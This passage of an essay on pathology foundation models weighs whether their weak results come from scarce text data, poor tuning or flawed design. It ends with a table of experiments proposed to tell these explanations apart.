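Xiong and colleagues report that performance still rises with more data, without a clear plateau, but more slowly than logarithmically, so each doubling of the data adds less to a score than the one before. *OpenMidnight* (2026) describes a different approach, an attempt to close the gap with proprietary models using public slides and less computing power. Its developers released the code and weights so that others can check the results.

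The shortage of text is hard to reconcile with the claim that the failures are conceptual. If pathology models do badly because they have learned from too few captions, then nobody has yet tried the approach properly. Tizhoosh also writes that progress won't come from further scaling of data. Text could be too scarce and scaling could still fail to help if today's methods make poor use of the data they have, but then the methods are the main problem and the shortage matters less.

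### The case against the current models

Much of the disappointing evidence comes from models that were not built for the task being tested. UNI and Virchow2 were not trained on text, so their inability to follow a written description doesn't show whether a broadly trained model could. Poor tuning may explain other failures, such as the collapse of the fine-tuned Virchow2 in the lung cancer study, which used the same learning rate for every encoder.

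Results from general-purpose models strengthen this case. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) reports that general chat models were better than pathology encoders at judging how similar tissue looks across different domains, though the test covered only slides with the standard pink and purple stain. The result is awkward for Tizhoosh because the chat models were not designed for tissue. It suggests that broad training with language can make up for the lack of a specialised design, at least on some tasks. But chat models still make serious errors when they diagnose tissue.

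Blaming the execution can also be too convenient, since someone can always say that a failed model needed more data or a better learning rate. In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) argue that adding language leaves important problems unsolved. How well a prompt works depends on the clinician's skill and the time available to write it, and a clinician in an emergency department may have little time or skill for rewording. Fine-tuning for one task can make a model worse at others. They also doubt that unlabelled data can replace targeted labels for teaching subtle clinical distinctions.

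The proposed solution is "context-switching", in which a model adjusts to a new specialty, population or hospital during use, without retraining. A system might send a skin case to one component trained on images and another trained on clinical notes, then combine their answers. If slides are missing, it might use laboratory results instead. This would be a major redesign, but it would keep the idea of a broadly trained model with many uses.

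### Is a frozen base what the report described?

Defenders of today's encoders can also reply that these models deliver what was promised. Bommasani and colleagues described a foundation model as an incomplete base on which people build many task-specific models, and a frozen encoder with small classifiers fits that description.

Critics answer that the idea is hardly new by this standard. Before pathology foundation models existed, laboratories commonly froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and trained an aggregator on its embeddings. The 2021 definition does not require unlabelled pretraining data, so it arguably covers that network too. Xiong and colleagues themselves compare adapting a pathology foundation model with adapting a ResNet-50 to tissue.

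The newer encoders are better bases, and the best of them beat networks trained on photographs at searching for similar slides and, with frozen weights, at finding dividing cells. These gains are worthwhile, but they improve the old method of reusing a pretrained network rather than replace it. PathAI's chief executive writes in The Pathologist that "Pathology is not one problem; it is thousands," so reuse can be valuable even though it isn't new.

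The defence also fails against people who promised more. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* describes general features that users can adapt "with little additional supervision", which is a claim about how many labels a new task needs. Xiong and colleagues define pathology foundation models as usable for diverse tasks "without retraining". Current models meet that definition if it means that the encoder stays fixed, but most don't if it means that a hospital has nothing to train.

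### Which results would tell the explanations apart?

Tizhoosh ends by proposing tests for future models. Developers should leave out each hospital in turn and test on its data, alter the images by rotating them, compressing them and changing the stain, and measure calibration. They should also check how often the closest slide in an archive, or the majority of the closest three or five, has the right diagnosis. He sets no pass marks, since these may vary by task.

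Such tests would reveal whether a model is good enough, but not why it fails. A poor score on a new hospital's slides could result from narrow training data, an unsuitable objective or a flaw in broad pretraining itself. Separating these explanations requires experiments that change one thing at a time:

| Experiment | Result that would blame current models | Result that would blame something deeper |
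|---|---|---|
| Pretrain DINOv2 and a method designed for tissue on the same slides with the same computing budget | The two do about equally well | The tissue method is clearly better, so borrowing from photography was a mistake |
| Train an image-text model on ten times as many pathology reports, then describe diagnoses missing from them | Accuracy approaches that of a trained classifier | Accuracy levels off far below it |
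| Adapt an encoder with LoRA and train a small network from scratch on the same 50, 500 and 5,000 labelled slides, then test both at a new hospital | Better tuning recipes give the encoder a clear lead when labels are scarce | The small network does as well even with 50 slides |
| Shorten one encoder's embeddings step by step and repeat the same tasks | Scores barely change until the embeddings are very short | Scores fall steadily from the first cut |

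A win for the tissue method would support both Tizhoosh's criticism of current designs and his hope for better foundation models. The comparison with a small network is the harshest test of broad pretraining, because a foundation model should help most when labels are scarce. For a fair comparison, the small network would need careful tuning, and a second version of the test would need to start it from weights pretrained on photographs.

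Shortening the embeddings is the experiment that would take the least computing, since it needs no new pretraining. A laboratory could compress its saved Virchow2 embeddings from 1,280 numbers to 640, 320 and 160, and retrain its aggregators at each length. Weller and colleagues found that scores on LIMIT depended heavily on embedding length. If tumour classification stayed accurate at 160 numbers while a search for unusual combinations of features got much worse, the single-embedding limit would matter for open-ended search but not for most of the tasks for which people now use these encoders.
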